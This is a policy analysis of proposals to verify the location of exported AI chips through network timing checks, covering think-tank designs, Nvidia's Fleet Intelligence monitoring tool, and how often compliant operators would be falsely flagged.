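A mixed network would spend more on landmarks where small errors matter most. Rented servers are adequate in places like Johor, where the margin is more than a thousand kilometres and several landmarks can be checked against each other. The case for owned and secured servers is much stronger near Taipei, Seoul and Gdansk, where an error of a few tens of kilometres could clear the wrong chip. If 80 ordinary landmarks cost $7,500 a year each and 20 secured ones cost $25,000 each, the network would cost $1.1 million a year.

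## What have the technical proposals specified, and where do they differ?

A landmark network also needs an operator, a list of chips to check, and a rule for what happens when a check fails. Between January 2024 and September 2026, American think tanks published five reports that address these choices, and an unsigned outline set out the most detailed design. The proposals agree on the physics but differ, mostly on whom to trust and how severe the consequences of a failed check should be for the chip's owner.

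### From on-chip controls to a job for BIS

The first proposal was *Secure, Governable Chips*, which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote for CNAS in January 2024. It covered the general use of security mechanisms built into AI chips. Their uses included verifying a chip's location and enforcing an operating licence that the chip would have to renew to keep working.

Later proposals kept the CNAS report's classification of owners who might cheat. Minimally adversarial owners spend little on cheating and badly want to avoid discovery. Covertly adversarial owners spend much more but still want to stay hidden. Openly adversarial owners spend heavily and don't care who notices. IAPS's examples of the three groups are, in order, US technology companies, international shell companies and rogue states. Shell companies are the main smuggling route, so the covert group matters most for export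 controls. IAPS thinks a timing check would probably deter this group, because they would have to keep every reading plausible to stay hidden.

Aarne also co-wrote the IAPS study that followed in April 2024. It narrowed the subject to software that could run on existing chips, and it distinguished showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country from the harder task of locating it anywhere in the world. It left open who should verify locations and what oversight would prevent misuse.

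CNAS addressed the subject again in December 2024 in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a primer by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri. Burga later told AI Frontiers that a timing check would not reveal the chip's exact location or anything about what the customer was doing with it.

By August 2026, the question had become who would carry out the verification. Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that BIS could put into practice in about a year under its existing rules, and assigned each step to a particular party. In a report a month later, CSET asked whether location verification was worth doing at all.

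### Who wrote the outline?

The implementation outline has no listed author or date. It cites the December 2024 primer, so it can't be older than that, and a copy existed by November 2025. It has the same title as the IAPS study but describes that study as other people's research, so someone else probably wrote it.

O'Gara and colleagues describe nearly the same design as the outline and cite nine of its ten listed papers. Both documents also misspell the researcher Padmanabhan's name as "Padamanabban", so either they share an author or one borrowed from the other.

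Seven professors gave interviews for the outline, and three of them had built or tested methods like the one it proposes. AbdelRahman Abdou developed the CPV triangle test, Katharina Kohls developed VerLoc, and Zachary Weinberg led the study of VPN servers. According to a note at the top, the document should not be taken as a statement of the professors' views.

### The seven steps

1. The operator sets up landmarks, mostly on rented servers. Countries that legally import many AI chips come first, with extra landmarks near risky borders.
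2. The landmarks ping each other and fit a curve that converts a delay into a maximum distance. About 95 per cent of their measurements fall below the curve.
3. The chip's owner configures the data centre's firewall to let the landmarks' messages through.
4. The chip opens an encrypted connection to one landmark. Each side proves its identity with a certificate, which the chip has held since manufacture.
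5. The first landmark gives the chip's network address to other landmarks within range of its claimed location. Each of them connects to the chip, pings it about 20 times in a row and keeps the minimum RTT.
6. The landmarks convert their minimum RTTs into distances, sign the results and share them. They then combine the distances into a region, preferably with the method of Sheng and colleagues, which tolerates some dishonest landmarks.
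7. The landmarks repeat the measurements over hours or days. If the readings stay suspicious, analysts compare them with the route the messages took, databases of network addresses, and information from internet providers.

The curve in the second step is a calibrated bound, and some pairs will fall outside it. If the landmarks measured 200 pairs, about ten would be farther apart than the curve's limit for their delay. If a chip's connections are like the landmarks' own, each circle has a one-in-twenty chance of missing the chip. If the errors are also independent, ten circles will all contain the chip only about 60 per cent of the time. This is another reason to use a method that can discard a few of the smallest limits, even if every landmark is honest.

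The 5 per cent of measurements that fall outside the curve come from unusually fast connections, so it would still be safer to use the fibre or vacuum limit when clearing a chip.

Twenty pings at an RTT of 20 milliseconds also take less than half a second, so a busy period that lasts all evening would slow every one of them. The repeat measurements in the last step are therefore essential to treat honest owners fairly.

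The outline is vague about whether the accelerator signs each timed reply or only the messages that set up the connection. If it signs only at the start, a computer near the landmark might answer the pings while the accelerator is somewhere else. Signing after the timed exchange, as in distance bounding, would prevent this without lengthening the round-trip time.

The outline overstates accuracy. It calls for precision of tens to low hundreds of kilometres and cites Sheng and colleagues for a figure of about 100 km in the United States, but fewer than half of the honest hosts in that test achieved it. The outline does add that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

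### The main choices side by side

| Proposal | Who runs the landmarks | Who knows where each chip belongs | What follows a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Undecided; chip makers or an agency such as BIS | A central registry, as a useful addition | An investigation, or limits on the chip |
| Implementation outline | Undecided; security companies could help | A registry, as a useful addition | More measurements, then an investigation; limits on the chip possibly later |
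| Avellar and Grunewald | Chip makers | A central registry | An investigation, with video or on-site inspections |
| CSET | A third party certified by BIS | One body responsible for each chip | A physical inspection |

### Who starts the exchange

In the outline, the chip contacts a landmark first, but the landmarks measure the delay. This order is practical because firewalls usually accept outgoing connections more readily than unexpected incoming ones. Firewalls remain a problem, though, because the other landmarks still have to connect to the chip in the fifth step.

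Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS periodically ask exporters or owners to make their chips ping the nearest landmark. This suits an agency with few staff, but it gives the owner notice. An owner with a week to respond could fly a few chips back from Shenzhen to Malaysia for the check, though moving 10,000 would be much harder. For a different check, in which BIS asks owners to send in randomly chosen chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a deadline of 24 to 48 hours. A similar deadline would make sense here, and an automatic daily check would be better still.

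### Who runs the landmarks

Whoever controls a landmark can make a chip pass the location check by reporting a false time, so the operator needs a reason to be honest. Chip makers are the obvious candidates to run landmarks because they already control the firmware and the keys, but they also profit from sales to smugglers. The CAIS Action Fund quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable".

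The Chip Security Act would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A chip maker that ran the landmarks would therefore be collecting evidence against its own customers. Even if it falsified nothing, it would have little reason to place landmarks where they would expose the most smuggling.

The CAIS Action Fund sees an advantage in leaving location data with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of a problem. The government would then have no live feed of chip locations. That could reassure foreign customers, who might be wary of a network run by a US agency.

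CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run both the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. This seems the best of the three arrangements, but it would take time to set up. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS has no accreditation system even for the outside auditors they would like it to use. The chip maker would still have to write the firmware and vouch for the keys, so a third party would reduce the conflict of interest without removing it.

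### Who knows where each chip belongs

IAPS and the outline both treat a registry as optional. A full record of sites may be optional if the aim is only to rule out that a chip is in a forbidden country, but the checker still needs a list of exported chips and a contact for each one.

A simple list of chips should be easy to make, because chip makers already give each recent chip its own certificate. Tracking owners and sites is harder. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS has the quantities and buyers from licence applications and export filings, but these records add up shipments over time and don't show what is in a building today. BIS does require one group of approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and it could extend that rule to others.

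Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep a central registry of accelerator serial numbers and owners. Ideally, it would include resales between foreign companies, but some foreign governments and resellers may not cooperate.

CSET focuses more on who is responsible for tracking chips. If each seller answers only for its own sale, a chip can change hands three times and end up with a shell company that no longer exists. CSET would make one body responsible for knowing the chip's intended location throughout its life and for reporting when the chip is somewhere else. That body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. It would still depend on owners to report resales, but it would be clearly responsible for following up.

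### Ask questions, or limit the chip?

In most of these proposals, a failed check leads to an investigation. The alternative is region locking, in which a chip stops working or loses some functions until it can confirm its location. IAPS compares this to printers that reject ink cartridges from another region. A milder version would slow the chip's connections to other chips while the owner explained the failed check. The chip could still do small jobs, but it would be much less useful for training a large model.

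The choice between an investigation and a lock matters most after a chip has been smuggled. If the only consequence is an investigation, the owner of a smuggled chip in Shenzhen can block the landmarks and keep using the chip, while investigators may find only an empty office in Malaysia. With a lock, blocking the landmarks doesn't help the owner, because the chip needs regular confirmation to keep working.

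The drawback of a lock is that an honest owner's network fault can cause an outage. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that when a slow reply can't rule out a restricted country, regulators could assume that the chip is there. That assumption may be acceptable if it leads to a phone call, but not if it shuts down a hospital's servers. The outline would allow automatic limits only after thorough tests of the system's accuracy and security.

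A lock is also harder to build. IAPS notes that the chip would need a reliable clock to measure how long ago it last confirmed its location. The owner must also be unable to remove the lock by reinstalling older firmware. The H100 seems to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges it probably too weak for some on-chip controls. Those controls might require new chips.

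The same report estimates that adding location checks to a chip with a FlexHEG, the sealed secure processor that Petrie and colleagues proposed, would take less than a year. But it argues that a strong FlexHEG could make location checks unnecessary, because governments could control how the chip was used wherever it was.

The politics currently favour investigations over mandatory locks. The CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause in the Chip Security Act that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geofence. According to Transformer, when Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, Nvidia replied that they contained no kill switches. Nvidia would find it much harder to give that reassurance if a lock were mandatory.

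Governments could also reward owners and chip makers for passing checks, which would give honest companies a reason to want the checks to work. rebuilding.tech proposes giving companies wider access to allied and neutral markets, but not to China or Russia, if they build better security into their chips. IAPS and O'Gara et al. argue that reliable checks could reduce the need for blanket restrictions on countries that smugglers pass through.

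### CSET's mixed verdict

CSET compared timing with the alternatives more systematically than the earlier proposals did. Its researchers considered inventory software, inspections (in person, by mail and by video), and three kinds of geolocation: satellite positioning, clues from the networks a chip connects to, and timing. They judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

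Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. CSET prefers a central timing system, with inspectors following up on the leads it produces.

Under CSET's proposal, each company could choose its own method during a trial period, so timing would not be compulsory at first. BIS could then require the best methods or keep the rules flexible. But Feldgoise said that a method should have to meet all four criteria to qualify, which for now would limit companies to timing or inspections.

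CSET concludes that location verification would improve enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also finds "significant shortcomings" that limit the method's net value and says they have received too little attention. Feldgoise expects the extra expense to deter some smugglers but thinks it is impossible to know how many.

Avellar and Grunewald sound more confident than CSET, rating the method's effectiveness as "high", the same as for on-site inspections. But they acknowledge that owners could evade it, and they judge a method by whether it makes evasion more costly, even if it doesn't prevent it. By that standard, the two reports are closer than their wording suggests. CSET's caution fits the evidence better, since nobody has tested the method against smugglers.

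### Can the industry do it, and how soon?

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups objected to the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements in a letter to Congress. According to Transformer, they called the requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards first. They also wanted proof that the technology worked "at a global deployment scale". In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

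The CAIS Action Fund replied that the industry opposed deployment and then cited the lack of it as evidence against the idea. It also noted that Nvidia itself had called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

Nvidia may have conceded less than its statement suggests. AI Frontiers quotes Nvidia as describing a system that would send "limited telemetry", including information on location. Telemetry is data that a chip reports about itself, and such a system could report a location without using landmarks or protecting against a dishonest owner.

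Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, gave a stronger account in November 2026, saying that Nvidia's representatives responded to the bill's measures in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The bill also accepts inspections and company declarations, so the remark doesn't show that Nvidia thought a secure timing check was feasible.

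The trade groups also pointed out that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks. A landmark can't time the chips in these data centres. The CAIS Action Fund replies that these sites could instead use on-site audits or a certificate from a US company that keeps secure control of the chips. That answers the legal objection but leaves those chips outside the timing system.

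Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that the proposal doesn't match how companies build, deploy and move chips. The point about movement is fair, because delay measurements can't track a chip while it is packed for shipping.

The argument about timing is confusing because the estimates cover different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Where it comes from |
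|---|---|---|
| As little as 6 months | Location checks using features already in Nvidia's chips | IAPS, cited by Transformer |
| About 1 year | Near-term checks on exports, including timing | Avellar and Grunewald |
| 2 to 4 years | A network of servers that ping chips | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| 2 to 3 years | A major change to a chip's architecture | Critics of the bill, cited by Transformer |
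| 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread widely | Full on-chip controls | CNAS in January 2024, cited by *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

The first version of the bill gave companies 180 days, which critics said was too short if the companies had to redesign their chips. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute replied that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the remaining firmware work probably wouldn't be large.

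Petrie's estimate is probably right for a basic check, especially if the operator starts with rented landmarks. A year is a reasonable target, and the March 2026 version of the bill, quoted by Rehman, allows that long. The longer estimates are more realistic for region locks or a separate secure processor, which need new hardware. Rehman argues that even the new deadlines are far too long and that the Commerce Department should act well before them.

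The trade groups have a better case on scale. O'Gara and colleagues list several unanswered questions, including how accurate timing would be near restricted countries, how to keep false alarms low, and whether the system could handle millions of chips. A trial on a few thousand chips in Southeast Asia, with no penalties for failed checks, could begin to answer these questions, which more study on paper won't settle. CSET's trial period would be a good time to run it.

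## What has Nvidia built, and what can it show?

While the think tanks were publishing designs, Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence, software that data-centre operators install to monitor their GPUs. By November 2026 it covered more than 100,000 GPUs. It gives a location for each server. Nvidia has documented the monitoring and attestation in detail, but not how the software works out the location, how accurate the result is, or how often it is wrong.

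### From optional to required

The first public account was a December 2025 Reuters story carried by The Standard. Reuters' sources said Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, and had demonstrated it privately but not released it. An Nvidia official said the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to give a chip's rough location, about as well as other internet services can. Blackwell chips would get the software first because they have more security features for attestation than the older Hopper and Ampere chips. Nvidia was considering what it could do for those older chips.

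Nvidia described the product differently in its own post that month, as an opt-in service that customers install to spot power spikes, overheating and failing parts. Nvidia didn't mention communication delays, smuggling or export controls there, but it did say that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The evidence that the tool uses timing therefore comes from the official's remark to Reuters.

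Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia offers it free to those who own, operate or rent its data-centre GPUs. Nvidia also open-sourced the agent, the part that runs on the customer's servers. Early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

Enrolment stopped being purely voluntary in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require all "non-US Neocloud providers" (specialist companies that rent out GPUs for AI) to use the tool. It said this would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites in person.

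Nvidia was under political and regulatory pressure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, linked the announcement to Huang's coming appearance before Congress. New US rules on remote access had taken effect on 19 November. They require exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies in countries barred from buying those chips, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

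It isn't clear who has to enrol. The requirement depends on the provider's nationality, but the risk of smuggling depends more on where the chips are. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) mentions International Computer Concepts, an Illinois-based Nvidia partner that set up a hub in Malaysia in 2026. If a US company like this rented out GPUs there, it might not count as a non-US provider. Nvidia also didn't give a start date, or say whether chips it had already sold must be enrolled or what would happen to a provider that refused.

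### How Fleet Intelligence works

The agent is a program that runs on the server's CPU, not on the GPU. According to Nvidia (2026), it uses less than 100 megabytes of memory and less than 1 per cent of the CPU's capacity.

1. The operator creates an enrolment token, which works like a temporary password, and uses it to register each server with Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, the server should appear in an online dashboard within one to five minutes.
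2. The agent collects data about the GPUs and the server. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the items, which include serial numbers, internet addresses, temperatures, power use and memory errors.
3. The agent sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service, which looks for faults and shows the results in the dashboard.
4. Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, the agent obtains a signed report from each GPU that supports this. Nvidia's attestation service then returns a pass or a fail.
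5. The operator can download an inventory of the enrolled servers, with their locations, serial numbers and latest attestation results.

The tool monitors Hopper chips but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Version 1.4 added monitoring for the older A100 and for the L40 and L40S, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. Nvidia hasn't broken down its figure of 100,000 GPUs by generation or country, so there is no way to tell how many provide signed evidence or how many are in Southeast Asia.

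The software itself also makes sending data to Nvidia optional. Nvidia's *Architecture* shows that the agent can write its results to a local file instead. This might suit the air-gapped data centres that trade groups worry about, but an auditor would then receive a file produced by the operator's own computer, with no independent check on where that computer was.

### Where does the location come from?

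Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists a city, region, country, latitude and longitude for each server. The sample entry is evidently made up, so it shows only what a location looks like in the report. It places a server in Baltimore, but the coordinates are about 27 km south of the city centre and the region code is one that Amazon uses for its data centres in Northern Virginia. It also marks the server as verified while recording a failed attestation. The coordinates have four decimal places, enough to specify a spot about 10 metres wide, but a program can print that many digits even when only the country is known.

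There are at least three ways the tool could fill in these fields.

| Possible source | Evidence that the tool uses it | How a dishonest operator could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| A label from the operator | Nvidia documents labels for grouping servers | Enter a different label |
| The server's public internet address | Nvidia documents collecting it, but not using it to find a location | Send traffic through a computer in another country |
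| Delay to Nvidia's servers | An Nvidia official's remark to Reuters | Add delay, or alter the agent if the agent does the timing |

The label is called a compute zone, which Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes as a group of machines in similar locations, such as a data centre, state or country. Operators first created these zones in the dashboard. They now set the label through the agent, and Nvidia treats it as optional when a server enrols. An operator could label a server in Shenzhen "Kuala Lumpur", so the existence of compute zones doesn't show that the software can detect where hardware is. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* inferred from them that it can.

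The coordinates could plausibly come from an address lookup. Commercial databases that match internet addresses to places usually return a city, region, country, latitude and longitude, the same fields as in Nvidia's inventory. Such a lookup can easily give the wrong location. Nvidia lets operators send the agent's traffic through a proxy, an intermediate computer, as many companies do for ordinary security reasons. If Nvidia looked up the address of a proxy in Malaysia, a server in China that used it would appear to be in Malaysia.

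A proxy could also defeat a timing check that measures only how long a connection takes to open. A standard web proxy accepts one connection and opens another, so the landmark would measure the delay to the proxy. To measure the delay to the GPU, the landmark would have to time a reply that only the GPU could produce.

Nvidia's public documentation doesn't describe such an exchange. The release notes for version 1.5 mention new measurements of delay between the agent and Nvidia's service, but their stated purpose is to monitor performance and diagnose problems. The change log in Nvidia's *Releases*, which runs to version 1.3.0 of the agent, lists no feature for measuring location. The names of the agent's software packages don't refer to location or delay either.

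These lists don't rule out timing, because the agent builds on another open-source program, gpud, and Nvidia's servers could measure delays without a dedicated feature in the agent. The documentation also predates the November announcement, so Nvidia may have changed the method since. For now, an outsider can't check whether the location is based on a physical limit, a calibrated estimate or a database entry.

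If the tool does use delays, its accuracy depends on where Nvidia's servers are. A server in Singapore could easily show that chips in a Johor data centre were outside China, but one in Tokyo, about 5,300 km from Johor, couldn't, however direct the connection was. Nvidia hasn't published a list of the servers it uses for this.

Nvidia's servers would also have to do the timing, because the operator could easily modify the open-source agent to report shorter times. Keeping the code secret would be a poor defence, since a capable engineer could still alter the program.

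### What the tool can show about a chip

The tool provides much stronger evidence about some chips than others.

| State of the chip | What Nvidia receives | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell or Vera Rubin, enrolled and online | Monitoring data and a signed report each day | A genuine chip is running with correct firmware |
| Hopper or older, enrolled and online | Monitoring data only | The server claims to contain that chip |
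| Enrolled but switched off | No new data | When the server last made contact |
| Never enrolled | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone knows that the chip should be enrolled |

The signed report is the most dependable part. An operator with 1,000 Blackwell chips couldn't sell 200 of them, replace them with dummies and keep passing the daily check for all 1,000, because the dummies wouldn't have the right keys. The check would therefore stop the dummy-server trick alleged in the Super Micro case.

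But the operator could still send the 200 chips to Shenzhen and have a server in Johor forward each day's request to them. Only the extra delay would reveal this, and Nvidia's documentation doesn't show that anyone measures it. An auditor can therefore use attestation to confirm that the chips still exist and work, but their location in the inventory may come from a source the operator controls.

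With H100s, the operator wouldn't need to keep the chips connected. A modified agent could keep sending believable temperature and power readings for chips that had been removed from the building. Someone might notice odd patterns in the invented data, but it would have no signature to check. This gap is serious because many of the chips already in circulation are Hoppers. Nvidia could close part of it by attesting H100s and H200s through the same service.

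If a chip goes offline, the dashboard shows when its server last made contact. Version 1.8 added a chart of the percentage of machines online over the past ten days. An operator can remove a machine from the fleet by hand, or have the service remove it after a set time offline. Removed machines still appear in the inventory report, with the date of removal, so an auditor could ask where they went. But the service keeps data for 365 days by default, and the customer can change this period, according to the version 1.1 guide. A provider that expected an audit could choose a shorter period, unless Nvidia's new requirement prevents it.

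If the 200 chips in the example stopped reporting, the tool couldn't show why, but it could narrow down when they stopped and identify which ones to ask about.

Chips that never enrol leave no such record. Shell companies, small resellers and the universities that C4ADS linked to smuggling aren't neoclouds, so the new requirement doesn't obviously cover them. A smuggler could still buy chips through one of them and never install the agent. Nvidia could look for gaps by comparing enrolled serial numbers with its sales records, but it would need to know who had bought the chips from its distributors. The serial numbers also have to be accurate. Version 1.3 fixed a fault that had shown duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips, which could have looked like fraud or hidden a missing chip.

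So far, only 100,000 GPUs are enrolled, less than a quarter of the 450,000 chips that smugglers moved into China in 2024 and 2025, by the estimate Tavenner cites. The enrolled group also began with volunteers, who had little reason to hide anything, so a low rate of missing chips among them wouldn't be evidence of a low rate elsewhere.

Operators can ask for a signed version of the inventory, which is useful in an audit. The signature shows that the file came from Nvidia's service and that nobody has changed it since. But if the service recorded a false location, the file would contain that location and still have a valid signature.

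Even a correct location wouldn't show who is using the chip, which is the question behind the new remote access rules. The monitoring data wouldn't either, because it can show only that a GPU is busy. TechPowerUp says that Fleet Intelligence will help apply the remote access rules, but Nvidia announced the two measures separately and didn't explain any connection between them.

### Who should control the check?

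Nvidia argues for leaving control with the customer. The customer installs the agent, can read its source code, and can save a sample of the data to see what the agent collects. The agent can read the state of a GPU but can't change its settings, so a fault in the agent or in Nvidia's service shouldn't be able to shut down a data centre.

This approach also makes commercial sense. China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and other foreign buyers may also distrust a chip that reports to an American company. Operators who don't care about export controls still have a reason to install a tool that helps them find failing hardware. Lambda's chief scientific officer praised the tool's early warnings of failures.

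The objection to customer control is that the customer may be the smuggler. Tom's Hardware raised this objection to the original opt-in version, which a smuggler could decline to install. The November requirement removes that option for the companies it covers, as long as Nvidia enforces it. But those companies still run the agent, choose which parts of it are active and decide how its traffic reaches Nvidia.

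Nvidia also has a conflict of interest when it checks its own customers. In an audit, BIS could be relying on a report that the seller prepared from data the buyer supplied. Site visits by Nvidia wouldn't remove this problem, although they would make it harder for a provider to invent an entire data centre.

Customer control and reliable evidence are more compatible than this dispute suggests. The concern about backdoors is that outsiders could tamper with a GPU or extract information from it. Preventing this doesn't require letting the customer change the measured location. The agent could pass a landmark's challenge to the GPU and return the reply without being able to alter the GPU or access the customer's work. The customer could still refuse to take part, but Nvidia or BIS would know. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could build location verification without weakening its chips'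 security, and a design like this gives good reason to believe them.

### What other companies offer

Intel can also check the identity of Nvidia GPUs. Its Trust Authority service can attest an Nvidia H100 or B200 together with the protected virtual machine using it, and gives the customer one combined result (Intel, 2026). The service covers the Hopper generation, which Fleet Intelligence leaves out.

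This would give an auditor a second check on whether a GPU is genuine, but it wouldn't show where the GPU is. The service was designed for customers who want to protect data on rented machines, and they may not mind which building the machines are in. To turn it into a location check, Intel or someone else would have to add timed challenges from landmarks.

A check based only on Fleet Intelligence would also miss accelerators from other makers, because the tool supports only Nvidia's GPUs. The landmarks needn't be tied to one manufacturer. If AMD or another company made an accelerator that could answer a timed challenge with its own key, the same server in Singapore could time both that accelerator and an Nvidia chip.

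## How often would compliant operators be flagged, and what else goes wrong?

Nobody has published how often a timing check flags compliant AI data centres, for Fleet Intelligence or any other system. The rate depends on the network and on how the checker handles a slow or missing reply. AI Frontiers suggests treating every very broad feasible region as a red flag, which would raise the rate.

### What can go wrong at an honest site

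Most ordinary failures lead to an inconclusive result or no reply. Occasionally, a misplaced landmark or a calibrated bound that is too tight wrongly excludes the chip's true location.

| Failure | Usual result | Does waiting help? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent detour | Inconclusive | No |
| Congestion | Inconclusive | Usually |
| Routers giving pings low priority | Inconclusive or no reply | Sometimes |
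| Firewall blocking the landmark | No reply | Not until the owner changes the settings |
| Site cut off from the internet | No reply | No |
| Maintenance or outage | No reply | Yes, unless the chip has gone for good |
| Chip in transit or storage | No reply | Only once someone installs it |
| Wrong landmark coordinates | Wrong exclusion, or a circle in the wrong place | Not until someone corrects the record |

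Most of these failures only slow the reply or stop it, so they can't cause a wrong exclusion.

Changing how chips and landmarks communicate can prevent some of these failures. When a host ignored pings, Alpay and Alpay timed its response on an open port instead. Having the chip contact the landmark first avoids part of the firewall problem. The implementation outline suggests giving owners several landmark addresses, so that one broken landmark doesn't make every chip that depends on it seem to have disappeared.

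Wrong landmark coordinates are rarer but more dangerous for an honest operator. Izhikevich and colleagues found an example while looking for misplaced measuring probes. Public records put one of the internet's root servers in Concepción, Chile, but its operator now thinks it is probably in Santiago, about 430 km away. Fifty-three probes near Santiago got replies from this server faster than light in fibre could travel to Concepción and back. If the researchers had relied on that server alone, they would have concluded that all 53 were misplaced. They avoided this mistake by requiring servers from two operators to agree.

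An AI data centre in Santiago would have faced the same accusation if that server had been a landmark. The operator would have struggled to rebut it, because the timings would have looked physically impossible. Such errors can also last for months. In 52 per cent of the corrections that Izhikevich and colleagues studied, the probe had produced impossible timings for at least 13 weeks before its owner updated its recorded position.

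### The published rates

The highest estimate comes from IAPS, which guessed that the vacuum-speed limit might fail to confirm more than half of nearby chips. IAPS gave no sample size or list of sites. It calls these failures false negatives because the check doesn't confirm a chip that is in a permitted place. An operator would call such a failure a false alarm if it led to an investigation.

The estimate can't apply everywhere, since a landmark can clear a chip in São Paulo on a far slower reply than one in Taipei.

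Abdou and van Oorschot (2019), in *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet*, report measured error rates for CPV, the triangle test. They used 80 PlanetLab research machines in North America, three as landmarks and 77 as machines to check, and repeated the experiment with 34 different triangles. They left out machines very close to a triangle's edge. When each check used 10 rounds of measurement, 4.1 per cent of results were false rejections of machines inside the triangle. The figure was 2.0 per cent with either 100 or 600 rounds.

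With simulated Wi-Fi delays added to the machines inside the triangles, the false rejection rate was 4 per cent. A data centre wouldn't connect its chips by Wi-Fi, but the result gives some idea of how much a noisy last link can affect false rejections.

These rates are probably too optimistic for AI chips in Southeast Asia, because the machines tested were on research networks in a well-connected region. In the BFT-PoLoc tests, a cutoff of 1,000 km would have rejected between 5 and 20 per cent of honest US hosts, depending on the number of measuring servers. CSET's summary gives no false-alarm rate.

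Allowing more time for replies reduces false alarms but also helps cheaters. *5G CATS* shows this trade-off on simulated mobile-network links. With ordinary 5G, honest replies varied so much that the checker could reject every reply relayed by fibre only if the relay covered at least 2,000 km. A faster and steadier radio setting narrowed the spread of honest replies to 2.6 milliseconds and cut that distance to 300 km. The simulated network carried no other traffic, so a busy one might do worse.

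### Ten diverted sites in a thousand

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false flags if few sites have diverted their chips. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sites have diverted chips, and the check flags 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the 990 honest sites. It would produce 9 true flags and about 50 false ones.

The check gives the right answer for 95 per cent of sites, but an investigator who visits a flagged site has only a 15 per cent chance of finding diversion. The next table varies only the false-alarm rate.

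| Honest sites flagged | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495 | 9 | 2% |
| 5% | about 50 | 9 | 15% |
| 2% | about 20 | 9 | 31% |
| 0.5% | about 5 | 9 | 65% |

The first row shows roughly what would happen if IAPS's estimate applied to every site and the checker flagged each failure. The third row uses Abdou and van Oorschot's best rate.

The number of diverted sites matters just as much, and nobody knows it. Feldgoise told Tavenner that prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but that the share still hidden could be 50 per cent or 90 per cent. Suppose investigators already know of 5 diverted sites. If half of all diversion is hidden, there are 10 in total, as in the example. If 90 per cent is hidden, there are 50, and the same check produces 45 true flags and about 48 false ones. The chance that a flagged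 site is diverted then rises from 15 per cent to almost half.

Anyone who quotes a false-alarm rate should also say what period it covers. If 5 per cent of honest sites fail each daily check and the checker flags every failure, the 990 honest sites will produce about 18,000 false flags a year, far more than BIS could follow up.

### Why repeating the check only partly helps

Suppose 50 honest sites failed today, 10 because their connections were congested and 40 because their traffic always takes an indirect route. The checker decides to flag only sites that fail three days in a row.

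About 950 honest sites have good routes, and each has roughly a 1 per cent chance of hitting congestion on a given day. If the days are independent, the chance of a site failing three days in a row is one in a million, so almost none of these sites are flagged. The 40 sites with detours fail every day and remain flagged. That leaves 9 true flags and 40 false ones, which raises the share of true flags only from 15 to 18 per cent.

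Abdou and van Oorschot's results fit this pattern. Increasing the number of rounds from 10 to 100 halved the false rejections, but adding another 500 rounds didn't reduce them further. The remaining errors probably came from fixed routes or the test's settings, which more rounds couldn't change.

The checker also has to spread the repetitions out. CPV's online demonstration takes one measurement every 300 milliseconds, so 600 rounds last only three minutes. Readings over several days are much more useful, but several days is still too short when an undersea cable is cut and takes weeks to repair.

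Because the bound is physical, extra attempts help only honest chips, so allowing them barely weakens detection. The main drawback is a wait of a few days before anyone starts to investigate.

### Count sites, not chips

All the chips in a building usually share a firewall, an internet provider and a route to the landmark, so if that route is slow, they all fail the location check at once. With 1,000 chips at each site, the 50 false flags in the example become 50,000 flagged chips, but still only 50 problems to solve.

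An analyst who treated the chips as independent would take a single bad firewall rule as overwhelming evidence of smuggling. If each honest chip had its own 5 per cent chance of failing, it would be practically impossible for all 1,000 to fail together by accident. But one fault can delay every reply that shares a route, so a thousand slow replies over that route are little stronger evidence than one.

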